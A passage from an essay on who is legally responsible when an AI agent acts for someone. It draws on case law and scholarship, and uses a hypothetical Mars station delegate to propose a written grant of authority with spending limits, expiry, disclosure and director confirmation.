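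Responsibility therefore usually falls on whoever deployed the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 Canadian case in which a passenger relied on wrong information about a discount from Air Canada's website chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. In June 2026 a Munich court likewise treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own statements, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026).

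Software can also make binding contracts. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) cites a federal law from 2000 under which a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts still have to decide when an action is attributable. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld automated trades at about 250 times the market price, which no human had specifically approved. When assessing knowledge, the majority looked to what the programmer had known and intended. Blycha and colleagues argue that this approach becomes harder to justify as systems behave in ways their makers did not foresee. That difficulty could arise with the delegate, whose programmers may never have thought about lending pumps.

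If the delegate's mistake harms the other crew, the organisation that runs the station would probably have to pay first, and could then try to recover the money from the delegate's developer. A California law stops developers and users from arguing in their defence that an AI caused harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation or argue that someone else shared the fault. A developer's contract may limit what the station can recover. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can ask users to approve an AI's actions afterwards, which makes a harmful result look like the user's own decision. If a director clicks "accept" on a report of the rover trip, the station should therefore keep its claims against the developer.

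Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals cancel some automated transactions if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct a mistake. With a 40-minute round trip, the director has no such opportunity before the delegate acts. But the rule protects individuals, so it may not help an organisation that runs a station.

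Scholars disagree about how much of agency law should apply to tools. DeMott suggests that apparent authority could help establish liability when someone presents a tool to outsiders as able to act for them. Mik doubts this, because customers may see a company and its bot as one entity, and the company is liable for its tool anyway. At the station, the other crew members would know the director and the delegate are distinct, so Mik's objection is weaker there.

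DeMott also considers the rule that a principal counts as knowing what their agent knows. Mik urges caution, partly because it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows". Light-time delay adds a stronger objection, because the rule would treat the director as knowing about a fault at minute 0 even though the news cannot reach Earth until minute 20.

The American Arbitration Association considers existing law less adequate than DeMott does. In a 2026 paper, reported in Forkast's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, it argues that contract and agency law are poorly equipped for autonomous agents. The cases so far suggest that it is often easier to identify who is responsible than to say which of a delegate's acts bind that person when the delegate has gone beyond its limits.

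The other side may also refuse to deal with a delegate. In March 2026 an American court barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts, although the account holders had authorised it. Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* explains that the users' permission did not override Amazon's prohibition. Baker McKenzie reports that the order has since been suspended during an appeal, so the question remains open. The director should still get the other crew's agreement before the delegate negotiates with them.

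### A written grant for the station's delegate

The director can settle many of these questions in a written grant of authority. The organisation that runs the station should sign the grant too, because it probably owns the pump, and people usually need permission to pass on powers they hold for someone else. Both stations should store a signed copy so that the other crew can check it without contacting Earth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that verifiable authority like this reduces the need to rely on appearances.

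The limits below are invented. They are based on *R* = 40 minutes and a director who takes 15 minutes to decide, so a considered answer takes 55 minutes.

| Term | What the grant allows or requires | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted decisions | The delegate may reorder the schedule, send the rover over surveyed ground and reserve equipment for other crews | None for these decisions; 55 minutes for any other |
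| Spending and risk limits | One trip may use up to 8% of the drilling reserve, and all trips the director hasn't yet reviewed may use up to 12%; the estimated chance of losing the rover must stay below 0.1% | Seconds to check; 55 minutes for anything over a limit |
| Expiry | Authority over each matter ends 55 minutes after the delegate reports it, or sooner if the director answers | None before then; afterwards the delegate can only hold, perhaps for eight hours if the director is asleep |
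| Disclosure | Each message states that a model is speaking, what it may do and whether the director has seen the request | Seconds to read, and perhaps a few minutes to check the grant |
| Confirmation | A promise to another crew becomes final only when the director confirms it | At least 40 minutes, and usually 55 |

Under these terms, the delegate may reorder the schedule immediately. If driving to the vent would use 12% of the drilling reserve and driving to the near edge of the plume would use 8%, the delegate may send the rover only to the near edge. The limit applies to all trips combined, so a series of small ones can't use up the reserve before the director can object.

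The expiry term lets the delegate decide alone only until a considered answer from the director could have arrived. If the director is still silent then, the delegate waits instead of treating silence as consent. But during solar conjunction no answer can arrive for days, and a 55-minute limit would leave the delegate waiting on almost every decision. The director should sign a separate grant for that period in advance, with a shorter list of permitted decisions and a longer expiry time.

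The director also needs to be able to withdraw the grant early, although a withdrawal will arrive at least 40 minutes after whatever prompted it. The grant should state that a withdrawal takes effect when it reaches Mars. If it took effect when the director sent it, the delegate could make promises without authority for 20 minutes, and nobody on Mars would know. Blycha and colleagues recommend recording the time between when an agent's authority legally ends and when the agent stops.

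Disclosure takes little time, and the law may require it. Vonk (2026) notes in *When your agent promises something that is not true* that since August 2026 EU law has required organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure also protects the director, because the other crew can't reasonably believe the delegate has a power that its own message rules out. The crew may trust the delegate less, but they will know more accurately what they can rely on.

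The confirmation term causes the most delay. The delegate can reserve the pump at once, but the promise becomes final only at minute 55, 40 minutes after the other crew must choose its repair plan. Until the promise is final, either side can usually withdraw. If six of a day's ten decisions fall within the limits and the other four wait 55 minutes, the average delay is 22 minutes per decision. This average understates the harm when a deadline passes during the wait.

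The delegate can give the other crew a binding promise by minute 15 only if the director has approved its terms before anyone asks. The director and the organisation could agree months earlier that any crew with a failing pump may borrow the spare for 48 hours, provided that the station's own pump has run for a week without a fault. The delegate would then only have to check the condition of both pumps, which takes seconds, and would not have to predict what the director would choose.
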